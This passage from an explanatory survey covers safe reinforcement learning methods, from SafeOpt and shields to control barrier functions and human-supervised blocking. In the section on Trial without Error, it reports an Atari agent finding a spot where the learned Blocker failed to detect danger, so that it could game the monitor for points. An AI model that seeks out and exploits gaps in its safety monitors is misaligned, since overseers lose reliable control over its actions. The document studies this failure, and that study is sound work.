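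*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves by induction that this kind of expansion is safe. The initial set is safe by assumption. If every setting in the current set is safe, every setting the learner adds is also safe, because its lean can't exceed the upper bound at a tested setting plus L times the distance. The proof requires all the confidence intervals to be correct at once. The algorithm chooses their width so that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of any failure over the whole run is at most δ.

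SafeOpt, published in 2015, was an early algorithm of this type, and many later algorithms build on it. As Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) explain in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to calculate the confidence intervals and tries only inputs that are safe with high probability. Many of these methods deliberately test inputs at the edge of the safe set, even when a different input is expected to earn more reward. Otherwise the learner could miss better inputs beyond that edge. If settings 5.5 to 7 earned no more than setting 5, a cart that chose settings only for their expected reward would not test them and would never find a better setting at 7.5.

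The method depends on a signal that rises before anything goes wrong. If the cart recorded only whether the load tipped over, the signal would be 0 at every setting up to the tipping point and 1 beyond it. No finite L allows that jump, and a reading of 0 just below the tipping point looks the same as one at setting 2.

The probability of tipping might be smooth, but measuring it still requires letting some loads tip. Estimating a probability of 0.10 to within 0.05 takes about 138 trips, and the load falls in about 14 of them. The lean sensor gives an equally precise reading in one trip, without the load falling. But the owner has to know beforehand that leaning comes before tipping, and how much leaning is too much. A learner without that knowledge could get it only by letting some loads fall.

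### Dead ends and unsafe gaps

SafeOpt assumes that the learner can jump to any input it has certified as safe. This works for a dial setting, but a cart in a warehouse has to drive from one position to another. It could enter an aisle too narrow to turn around in, where it would be safe but unable to come back. SafeMDP, a 2016 extension to tasks where the learner moves between states, certifies a state only if the learner can reach it through safe states and then return.

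Murali and colleagues apply the same rule in their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP. Their example is a rover whose moves have known results but which has to learn which places are safe. It starts in a known safe area with a known Lipschitz constant, and gets noisy readings of reward and safety wherever it goes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never enters an unsafe state. After a finite period of exploration, it also has a nearly optimal policy for the area it has certified as safe.

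They aim to reduce the computation. With a Gaussian process, computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings, so ten times as many readings take a thousand times as long. CoLSafe-MDP instead estimates the safety of a place from a weighted average of the readings within a distance λ. On a fixed grid, each new reading changes only a few running totals, so an update takes the same time however many readings came before.

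The drawback is that the margin of error never falls below Lλ, even with unlimited data, because the values at places up to λ apart can differ by that much. On the dial, averaging readings within one unit gives a margin of at least 0.1 instead of 0.05, and the initial reading would extend the safe range only to 5.0. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands more cautiously and needs more samples.

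CoLSafe-MDP was tested only in simulation, on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain where slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for a Gaussian-process method. CoLSafe-MDP never entered an unsafe state, while the Gaussian-process method did so once. The paper's claim that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states as the other method is harder to assess, because it reports 1,979 of them on a grid with only 1,600 cells.

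Expansion also can't cross an unsafe gap. Suppose the load sways dangerously between settings 8 and 8.5 but is steady again from 9 to 10. For each reading, the Lipschitz bound guarantees safety over an unbroken range around the setting the cart tried. That range can't extend across the gap, so the cart will never try setting 9, even if it is the best one.

The learner may be able to cross a gap in one variable by changing another. Lighter loads might not sway at all, and the cart could then unload, speed up through the gap and gradually add weight at setting 9. If no such detour exists, the learner has to start again on the far side, as Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) conclude for safe regions in general in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. Someone would then have to know that the far side is safe.

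### When the learner has to discover the dynamics

In the rover example, the destination of each move was known. If the dynamics are also unknown, a learner can't tell whether an action that looks safe leads to a state where harm is unavoidable.

Yang and colleagues analyse this case for deterministic environments. For each state and action, the learner keeps a list of the next states it can't yet rule out. They call a set of state-action pairs a feasible zone if all its states satisfy the constraint and every listed next state is also in the zone. A learner that starts in the zone can stay safe forever by taking only actions from it.

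They prove that the largest such zone can grow only if the list of possible next states gets shorter for some state-action pair outside it. Suppose the learner tries to add a group of pairs to the zone. Since the zone was already as large as possible, at least one pair in the group must have a listed next state outside the enlarged zone. The learner can add the group only after ruling out that next state. But it collects data only inside the zone, so it must use those data to rule out next states for pairs outside it. Lipschitz continuity makes this possible, because the learner can remove any next state that would require too sudden a change.

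Their algorithm alternates between finding the largest zone and shortening the lists. If there are finitely many states and actions, the zone and the lists stop changing after finitely many rounds. The final zone may still be smaller than the truly safe one. No further safe data could then settle the remaining cases, as in the trap that Sridharan and Yoo describe.

An earlier approach to unknown dynamics, by Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), treats safety as stability. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If the function falls from every state where it is below some level, a system that starts below that level stays below it. As a Gaussian process learns the dynamics, the learner can verify this for higher levels, and the safe region grows. (Barrier certificates also keep a system inside a region,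 but engineers supply them before learning starts.) Berkenkamp's method relies on manual resets at every time step, as Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, so the system hardly learns on its own.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Newer methods certify whole policies rather than states. Let J_c(π, f) be the expected cost of policy π if the dynamics were f, and let F_n be the set of dynamics models that are still plausible after n episodes. A policy is certified if

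J_c(π, f) ≤ d for every f in F_n

If F_n contains the true dynamics, a certified policy is within the limit in reality. As data rule out more models, more policies pass the test. The limit again applies to an average.

*ACTSAFE* (Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) introduces ActSafe, an algorithm that explores in two stages. It first ignores reward and chooses the certified policies that visit the situations its model is most uncertain about. After a fixed number of episodes, it starts to maximise reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy is within the limit. After enough episodes, the learner also finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by expansion. These guarantees require an initial set of safe policies, Lipschitz-continuous dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise and a known bound on how complicated the dynamics can be.

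The theory assumes that the learner knows which outcomes count as harmful (the cost function) but has to find out where its actions lead.

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe with a Gaussian process incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average prediction, ignoring uncertainty, did incur them. Planning pessimistically lowered the final reward somewhat.

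On Safety Gym tasks with camera images, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. Newly initialised networks contain no information about the robot, so training began with 200,000 steps in which unsafe behaviour was not penalised. Even at the permitted rate of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, this would be 5,000 unsafe steps, and without a penalty there may well be more. After this period, ActSafe violated the limit much less than the competing methods. The initial period made up less than 5% of the data, but it provided the knowledge that the theory assumes is available from the start.

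Wendl and colleagues start instead from a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. It takes the action if the sum is below the limit and otherwise switches to the cautious policy.

For instance, suppose the limit is 25 per episode and the cost so far is 10. If the forecast is 12, the total is 22 and the robot can go ahead. If the cost later reaches 14 and the forecast is 13, the total is 27, so the robot switches to the cautious policy. (The actual method discounts later costs.) Because the robot checks this at every step, it can visit places that the cautious policy would avoid, as long as it can still get back without exceeding the limit.

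The new policy trains inside the learned dynamics model, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from that point on, so it learns to avoid these interventions whenever it can safely earn more on its own. A bonus for uncertainty encourages exploration at the same time, so there is no separate stage of exploring without regard to reward. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average reward lost per episode approaches zero, and that every episode stays within the limit with high probability.

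These guarantees require a lot of the cautious policy. It must be safe under every dynamics model that is plausible at the start. From any state, its expected cost must also be no higher than that of the best feasible policy. If the cart ends up in a crowded aisle that the cautious policy would never have entered, the policy must still be able to get the cart out.

SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from training with different dynamics. The researchers also trained it on a physical remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 decisions per second. Here the cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout and ended up earning about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

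Nobody can check a policy against infinitely many plausible models, and the earlier methods handle this difficulty only approximately. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw M models at random and require the policy to satisfy a slightly stricter limit in each. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the true dynamics, the policy is also safe in reality.

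If each sample is close enough with probability q, the number needed for a failure probability of δ is about

M ≈ log(1/δ)/q

The researchers prove that q is at least e^(−m(B²/2 + φ)), where m is the number of state variables, B bounds how far the true dynamics can differ from the initial guess, and φ grows as the closeness requirement becomes stricter. With m = 4, B = 2 and φ = 3, this is e^(−20), or about two in a billion. With δ = 0.01, the guarantee requires more than two billion samples. Vignola and colleagues concede that the number can be large and report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover a run with fewer samples.

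Their learner also explores differently, maximising reward only among safe policies expected to yield at least a certain amount of new information. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy already meets it, and exploration ends when no safe policy does. The final policy is nearly optimal only compared with policies connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies, so unsafe gaps are an obstacle here too.

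This method was also tested on a race car, with three repetitions and an initial policy based on recorded drives of the real vehicle. The cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions with the obstacle. The method improved on the initial policy and kept the cost within the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs during training. Because the limit was above zero, the car could have hit a tyre and still stayed within it.

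The two hardware tests show that the approach can work outside simulation, but both involve one small car, one course and a handful of repetitions, so they can't establish that failures are rare. The cars also used neural networks, and the disagreement between these networks is only an estimate of their uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice, but networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong.

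### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

All these guarantees depend on their assumptions. A failure probability of 1% doesn't include the chance that those assumptions are false.

Suppose the lean actually rises by 0.05 per unit up to dial setting 4, where the load begins to slide, and by 0.3 per unit after that. The lean is then 0.10 at setting 2, as the sensor showed, and 0.65 at setting 5.5, above the limit of 0.5. With the assumed L of 0.1, the cart would certify setting 5.5 as safe and violate the ban on its first step outward. With the correct L of 0.3, it would have moved only to about 3.2 and then to about 4.1, where the sensor would begin to detect the change.

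Testing more settings around 2 would not have revealed the mistake. The assumption is about settings the cart hasn't tried, and safe data can contradict it only if the steep part begins within the range already explored. An owner who isn't sure can choose a larger L, but this slows expansion. With L = 1, the first step would be from 2 to 2.35.

Gaussian processes have a similar weakness. Their length scale specifies how far apart two inputs can be and still have similar outcomes. In simulations, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) set it to four times its true value, which made the modeled function much smoother than the real one, and safety violations occurred in 12.57% of runs. Planning with only the average prediction is the extreme case because it treats the uncertainty as zero. It led to unsafe exploration in the experiments with ActSafe and with sampled models.

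One remedy is to assume less. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) proposes LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety relies only on a known Lipschitz bound. Most of the Gaussian-process guarantees also need a bound on the function's norm, an abstract measure of its complexity. Murali and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant can be more intuitive to estimate from data. An engineer may well know roughly how quickly a load can start to lean, but probably not the norm of the function that describes it. But the Lipschitz bound still has to be correct, and LoSBO would have made the same mistake on the dial.

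Another option is to correct the margins during operation. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) adjusts the algorithm's caution according to how its earlier choices turned out. In the paper's tests, SafeOpt violated its safety requirement when the Gaussian process had the wrong length scale. The adaptive method kept the share of unsafe trials below a chosen target whatever length scale the researchers assumed. It reached about 87.5% of the best possible value, less than SafeOpt achieved by violating the requirement.

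This protection doesn't depend on the smoothness assumption, but the target must be above zero for the algorithm to learn from its mistakes. A target of 10% over 20 trials allows two unsafe ones. As under an average limit, the owner is allowing a limited number of unsafe trials and must be able to tolerate the harm they cause.

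## Rules and models given before learning starts

An owner who can't tolerate even a few unsafe trials may be able to avoid them by giving the learner more information before training. The argument for unsafe trials applied to a learner that starts with no information about the dynamics or the costs. For many machines, an engineer can supply at least part of this information. For example, an engineer can specify that the cart must not hit the wall at the end of the aisle, and can calculate its stopping distance from its speed and brakes. A program can then check each action before the cart carries it out.

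### Permitted states that lead to a crash

A list of forbidden states isn't enough for safety, because some permitted states lead unavoidably to forbidden ones. Suppose the cart's brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, and the only forbidden state is contact with the wall. At 3 metres per second, it needs 3²/2 = 4.5 metres to stop. If it is 2 metres from the wall at that speed, it will hit the wall whatever it does, but it won't break the rule until it makes contact.

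Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, call a state viable if some policy that starts there never enters a forbidden state. A permitted state that isn't viable is irrecoverable. If x is the distance to the wall and v the speed towards it, the cart's viable states are those with

x ≥ v²/2

A cart that starts in this set can stay safe forever, because braking fully always keeps it there. The set is also as large as possible, since a crash is unavoidable from any state outside it.

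### Reachability analysis

Few machines have such a simple formula. Reachability analysis instead computes the set by working backwards from the forbidden states. Suppose that once per second the cart can speed up by 1 metre per second, hold its speed or slow down by 1 metre per second. Each pass removes every state from which all three actions lead to a forbidden or previously removed state. Braking leaves the most room, so it is the only action that needs checking here. A cart that brakes from speed v travels v − 0.5 metres in the next second.

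The table shows the smallest distance to the wall, in metres, that survives each pass.

| Speed (m/s) | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 |

A fifth pass changes nothing, and the last column equals v²/2.

A more informative version computes a number for each state, the smallest distance the cart will ever have from the wall if it acts as safely as possible:

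V(s) = min( x(s), max_a V(s′) )

Here x(s) is the current distance and s′ is the state that action a leads to, or the worst such state if several are possible. A state is viable if V(s) ≥ 0. For the cart, V = x − v²/2.

Before each action, the filter calculates V for the next state. If V is at least zero, the cart carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest V. At 3 metres per second with 7 metres left, holding speed would leave 4 metres, but the cart would need 4.5 metres to stop, so it brakes.

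### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a similar filter from written rules. The designer writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The rules can therefore cover the past as well as the present, for example by requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds after opening. A program translates the rules into an automaton, which tracks whether the system has obeyed them so far. The designer also supplies an abstract model of the environment with finitely many states, which can be coarse but must include everything the real environment could do.

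The program then treats safety as a game between the system and the environment. The environment wins if it forces the system into a forbidden state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can always prevent this, and the program can find it by working backwards, as in the table. The shield allows only actions that keep the system in the winning region.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. If the cart is moving at 3 metres per second and is 9 metres from the wall, speeding up would leave it 5.5 metres away at 4 metres per second. It needs 8 metres to stop from that speed, so the list would contain only holding speed and slowing down. If the shield checked choices instead, the learner could propose speeding up, but the shield would replace that with holding speed or slowing down.

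The game treats the environment as an opponent, so the designer doesn't need to know exactly what it will do. If wet patches could halve the effect of the brakes, the model allows for them everywhere. The stopping distance doubles to v², and the cart has to brake at 9 metres, even if the floor there turns out to be dry.

The protection doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so it applies from the first step, however slowly the policy improves. The designer also doesn't have to model the reward for the cart to learn which route is fastest.

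### Control barrier functions

Robots usually move continuously, and engineers often protect them with a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h that is at least zero inside the set of states to stay in and negative outside it. The control input u must always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = h, for example, h can shrink no faster than e^(−t), so it never becomes negative.

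For the cart, h can be the same quantity as V, x − v²/2. If u is the acceleration, the distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − vu

With α(h) = h, the condition for a moving cart becomes

u ≤ h/v − 1

The filter finds the input closest to the learner's proposal that satisfies this inequality. In general this is a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. The table shows the result at 3 metres per second if the learner always proposes an acceleration of 0.5.

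| Distance (m) | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Executed acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The cart starts to slow down well before the last moment, whereas the reachability filter would not override the learner's actions until only full braking could prevent a crash.

The difficulty is finding h, which has to account for the stopping distance. Setting h = x doesn't work directly, because then dh/dt = −v, which the acceleration doesn't affect immediately.

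Ames and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, any controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the set. If noise or modelling errors push the system out, the controller brings it back. But it can do so only if the available control is strong enough outside the set. For example, at 3 metres per second with 4 metres left, h is −0.5, and the cart would have to brake at about 1.17 metres per second squared, which is more than its brakes can manage.

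### AlwaysSafe

An accurate model of the whole environment is often unavailable, but safety may depend on only a few features. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) uses a model of just those features to learn under a limit on the expected total cost. In one example, an electric taxi must not run out of power, and its safety model leaves out the passengers because the battery level doesn't depend on them.

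The model keeps the features that directly affect cost and any others that influence those features over time. The algorithm is given the exact dynamics and costs for all of these features, and it learns the remaining dynamics and the rewards.

The algorithm calculates two policies. The cautious policy chooses actions using only the safety features, so the algorithm can compute its expected cost exactly and keep it within the limit. But this policy may get less reward because it ignores other features that affect the reward. The ambitious policy uses all the features but relies on optimistic estimates of the dynamics that the algorithm hasn't learned yet.

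Those estimates can make the ambitious policy unsafe. In one test task, a costly action earns a reward only in a situation that arises in 90% of episodes. With a cost limit of 0.1, the policy may take the action in 0.1/0.9, or 11%, of those episodes. If the data still allowed the situation to arise in as few as 70% of episodes, an optimistic policy would take the action in 0.1/0.7, or 14%, of the episodes where it arises, and its true expected cost would be about 0.13.

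AlwaysSafe therefore runs the ambitious policy only if its expected cost is within the limit under every dynamics model consistent with the data so far. Otherwise it runs the cautious policy. One variant gradually lowers the limit it uses to plan the ambitious policy until the resulting policy passes this test. Simão and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs during training meets the original limit. This limit applies to the average cost, so AlwaysSafe can still take unsafe actions.

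In three small simulated tasks, all the AlwaysSafe variants stayed within the limit. An optimistic algorithm without the safety model exceeded it for hundreds of episodes on a grid with a cliff. However, every feature of that grid was relevant to safety, so AlwaysSafe had the complete dynamics from the start. In the other two tasks, only the variant that lowers the planning limit reached the best possible reward. The experiments used narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover runs of the ambitious policy.

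### CRABS

Luo and Ma's algorithm, CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), receives a list of forbidden states but no dynamics model. It starts from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, such as one that balances a pole upright when the task is to swing it.

CRABS learns a barrier certificate, a function h that must meet three conditions:

- h is at least zero in the starting state.
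- h is negative in every forbidden state.
- If h is at least zero now, it will still be at least zero after the policy's next action, for every next state that the learned dynamics model considers possible.

A policy that satisfies these conditions never reaches a forbidden state, provided that the true next state is always among those the model considers possible. The algorithm repeats four steps:

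1. It adds noise to the current policy to get new data. Before each noisy action, it checks that all the predicted next states have h ≥ 0. If no sampled action passes, it uses the certified policy's own action.
2. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and treats their predictions as the possible outcomes.
3. It searches for states where the third condition fails and adjusts h to correct them, while trying to keep or enlarge the region already certified.
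4. It improves the policy's reward while training it to satisfy the certificate.

Like the methods that expand a safe set by assuming smoothness, CRABS relies on predictions just beyond its data.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on two pendulum tasks and two tasks with a pole on a moving cart. In three of the four, the best policy has to operate close to the safety boundary. CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task. The other algorithms had at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the simple pendulum. Two of them had also received 40,000 steps of recorded data, and the comparison didn't count the unsafe trajectories in that data. However, SAC, which has no safety constraint, earned more reward than CRABS on both tasks with the moving cart.

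Sixteen runs without a violation are encouraging, but if every run had the same chance of a violation, that chance could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee, because a neural network's uncertainty estimates can be wrong and the search in step 3 can miss a bad state. A version with a fixed, handmade h had many violations and earned little reward. The tasks have only two to four state variables. Luo and Ma leave larger tasks as an open problem, because modeling them accurately takes much more data.

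### ATACOM

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) reshapes the learner's actions instead of accepting or rejecting them. It needs equations for the robot's motion and a formula for each constraint. Near a constraint, it scales down the part of an action that points towards the boundary but doesn't restrict movement along the boundary. It does this using only matrix calculations, without solving an optimisation problem at each step.

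The original version also scaled down movement away from the boundary, so a cart beside a shelf would have had trouble backing away. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, correct this in a version called ATACOM-DC. It first compensates for the robot's natural drift, then checks which constraints the proposed action would bring the robot closer to. Only those constraints affect the action.

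Magliano and colleagues tested ATACOM-DC in simulation, with 15 random seeds per experiment. A robot arm played air hockey, and a drone followed a moving target around an obstacle. ATACOM-DC learned faster than the original ATACOM. Both methods had close to zero violations, and ATACOM-DC usually had fewer or a similar number, except early in training, when it allowed more movement. ATACOM's safety guarantee assumes a perfect model, but the air hockey model left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller. They suggest that these omissions allowed small violations at higher speeds.

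### A filter without prior knowledge

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) shows how well a filter can perform if it has to learn about danger from scratch. Its method, SEditor, trains two neural networks. One proposes actions that earn reward, and the other adjusts them to reduce predicted future cost while preserving as much reward as possible. The second network can override the proposal completely.

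On Safety Gym and two racing tasks, SEditor violated constraints as rarely as once in 2,000 steps. This is one-fiftieth of the usual Safety Gym limit of 25 violations per 1,000 steps, but ten million steps at this rate would still include 5,000 violations.

| Method | Knowledge before learning | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|
| AlwaysSafe | Dynamics and costs relevant to safety | Average limit met in three small tasks |
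| CRABS | Forbidden states and a safe policy | None in four small tasks |
| ATACOM-DC | Equations of motion and constraint formulas | Close to zero in simulated robot tasks |
| SEditor | None | As low as one in 2,000 steps |

The tasks differ, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

### Wrong or missing rules

A filter can work exactly as designed and still allow a crash if its model is wrong. Suppose the owner assumes that the brakes slow the cart by 1 metre per second every second, but on a wet floor they slow it by only half that. If the cart were moving at 3 metres per second, 4.5 metres from the wall, the filter would classify it as safe. The filter would then brake fully, but the cart would still hit the wall at about 2.1 metres per second.

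Engineers can guard against this by assuming the worst plausible brakes or by adding a margin. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat larger set than the intended one. A designer who can bound the disturbance can make the intended set smaller, so that the larger one is still safe. The owner can also replace dangerous trials with harmless ones by measuring the brakes in an empty yard, as long as the yard's floor is similar to the warehouse's.

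A missing rule is harder to guard against. If nobody lists glass panels as a hazard, a shield designed only to avoid walls will let the cart drive into a panel, however wide a margin it keeps around the walls. The owner could discover the omission from the first broken panel, or a person watching the cart could block the action in time. The original argument still applies to unlisted hazards.

A rule can also cover the right hazard but apply too late. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a given rule that marks the permitted actions in every state. Its method executes the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal. If the cart's rule forbade only actions that cause contact within the next second, the cart could reach a state from which it can't avoid a crash, and eventually no action would be permitted. To preserve viability, the rule must also forbid actions that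 lead to such states.

Filtering also affects what the policy learns. Cai and colleagues store only the executed actions, so the learner never experiences the consequences of the unsafe actions it proposes and may keep proposing them. The filter therefore has to stay in place after training.

### Overcautious filters

A filter can prevent accidents by blocking most useful actions. Assuming the floor is wet everywhere doubles the stopping distance the cart must allow for, even if most of the floor is dry. If every action has some small chance of causing harm, a strict shield blocks them all.

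Alshiekh and colleagues design their shield to interfere as little as possible, so it forbids only actions that, according to the model, could endanger the system. Much of the unnecessary caution therefore comes from the model, and a more precise one can reduce it. For example, a floor sensor would let the cart use the shorter stopping distance on dry ground. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers probabilistic shields, which are used where small risks are unavoidable. They replace the ban with a limit on the probability of harm, so the owner again has to accept some unsafe actions.

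A filter can also leave a system stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) is about this problem. If the cart's goal is behind a long shelf and its controller always heads straight for the goal, the filter cancels the movement towards the shelf. The cart slides along the shelf to the point nearest the goal and stays there. A reinforcement learner is more likely to escape because it can learn that a detour earns more reward, but it has to try the detour first.

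### Large state spaces

Working backwards through every state quickly requires too much computation as variables are added. If each variable takes 100 values, the cart's distance and speed give 10,000 states, but a robot with six variables has a trillion.

Shields can reduce this computation through abstraction. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the computation depends on the safety rules and the abstract model, but not on parts of the real system that are irrelevant to safety, such as the colour of the cart's load. Abstraction doesn't help if most of the variables matter to safety, and somebody still has to build an abstract model that includes every dangerous behaviour. Barrier functions and ATACOM avoid listing states, but they need suitable formulas.

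Neural networks can replace both the list and the formulas. CRABS learns its certificate this way, but without a formal guarantee. D-ATACOM, a version of ATACOM, learns the constraints from data, so it needs some experience of violations. It normally learns to predict future violations as well as present ones, and starts with an unconstrained warm-up period.

Magliano and colleagues also tried learning only the immediate constraint, with a fixed safety threshold and no warm-up. This was faster and safer in the air hockey task where the policy sets the arm's velocity directly. The arm has no momentum in that task's model, so it can stop at once and every permitted state is viable. The braking cart has momentum, so its policy would still have to learn the stopping distance.

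## Learning what is unsafe from people

A filter can enforce only the rules that somebody has written down. The owner of the cart might recognise a dangerous turn on sight but be unable to define one with a formula. People can pass on this kind of knowledge by supervising the learner, rating its behaviour, demonstrating the task or answering questions. The argument for unsafe trials relied on the premise that nobody supplies the missing information, which is false when people teach the learner in these ways.

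They can prevent harm because a learner can get information about an unsafe action without carrying it out. It can propose the action, so that someone can stop it, or imagine it, by using a model to predict what would happen. Only carrying it out can cause a crash. In the two-worlds proof, for example, if a supervisor blocks the proposed fast trip only in the harmful world, the cart learns which world it is in from whether the trip is blocked.

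### Blocking actions before they happen

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watches every step while an agent learns to play a video game. If the agent proposes an action the person considers catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one. The agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward, so it can learn from the proposal.

Each decision becomes a labelled example for training a neural network, called the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would have stopped. The Blocker then replaces the person for the rest of training. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little, and relaxed it only as far as the agent needed to learn the game.

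Two of the researchers acted as supervisors in three Atari games. The supervision phase lasted 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so they chose one outcome per game to count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Player shoots its own barriers | Over 10,000 | 0 |
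| Road Runner | Player loses a life on Level 1 | Over 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

The agents still learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, but ten million frames at the remaining rate would include 1,000 deaths.

Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them kept causing them in all three games. In Pong, the reason seems to be the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action under its policy varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

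In Road Runner, the agent also had a reason to get past the Blocker, because dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of Level 1, where points are easier to score than on Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames, and the death rate with the retrained Blocker was 20 times lower. An agent that scores more whenever the Blocker fails is in effect searching for the Blocker's errors, so a low error rate on ordinary examples is weak evidence of safety.

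### The supervisor's hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic proposals the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic proposal. For Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The agent soon learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had avoided it that reliably from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A safer agent needs more supervision because it takes unsafe actions less often, which is also why a safer policy takes longer to measure.

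Catastrophes that occur late in a game cause a similar problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch this, or two and a half years at 0.8 seconds per frame. They conclude that their method would not scale to such games. Their suggestions include training an agent to seek out catastrophes while the person is watching. This would lower ρ, and the person would block the dangerous actions it proposes before they did harm. Another suggestion is to call the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory, but then the program that decides when to call must never miss a new danger.

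Robots that learn on real hardware still depend heavily on human supervisors. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the operator of a current system generally has to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's method trains a second agent to decide when to intervene and what to do, and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

### Rating imagined behaviour

A supervisor has to be present while the agent acts. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) instead ask a person to judge behaviour that has not happened. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), trains a generative model on recorded trajectories to predict where actions lead. It then uses this model to create hypothetical trajectories, and the person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of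 neural networks learns to predict the labels, and their average prediction determines the reward. Once the person is satisfied with these predictions, an agent uses the generative model to plan for the highest predicted reward.

The method creates four types of query:

- Trajectories on which the networks disagree most. A label here is likely to change their predictions.
- Trajectories with the highest predicted reward. If the networks wrongly predict a high reward for squeezing past a shelf, the person can correct this before a real cart tries it.
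- Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward. These add examples of danger that ordinary driving would rarely produce.
- Trajectories as different as possible from those already labelled. These help most early on, when disagreement between the networks is not yet a good measure of uncertainty.

To create a query, ReQueST searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J scores the trajectory on one of the four criteria and p is its probability under the generative model. A large λ keeps queries realistic. With λ = 0, a query can include sequences of states that could never follow one another.

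Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that label each step according to the true reward. In one task, the agent started in the lower left corner of a square during training but later started in the upper right corner, near a trap. ReQueST learned to identify every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that could request labels only for places they had visited failed 75% of the time.

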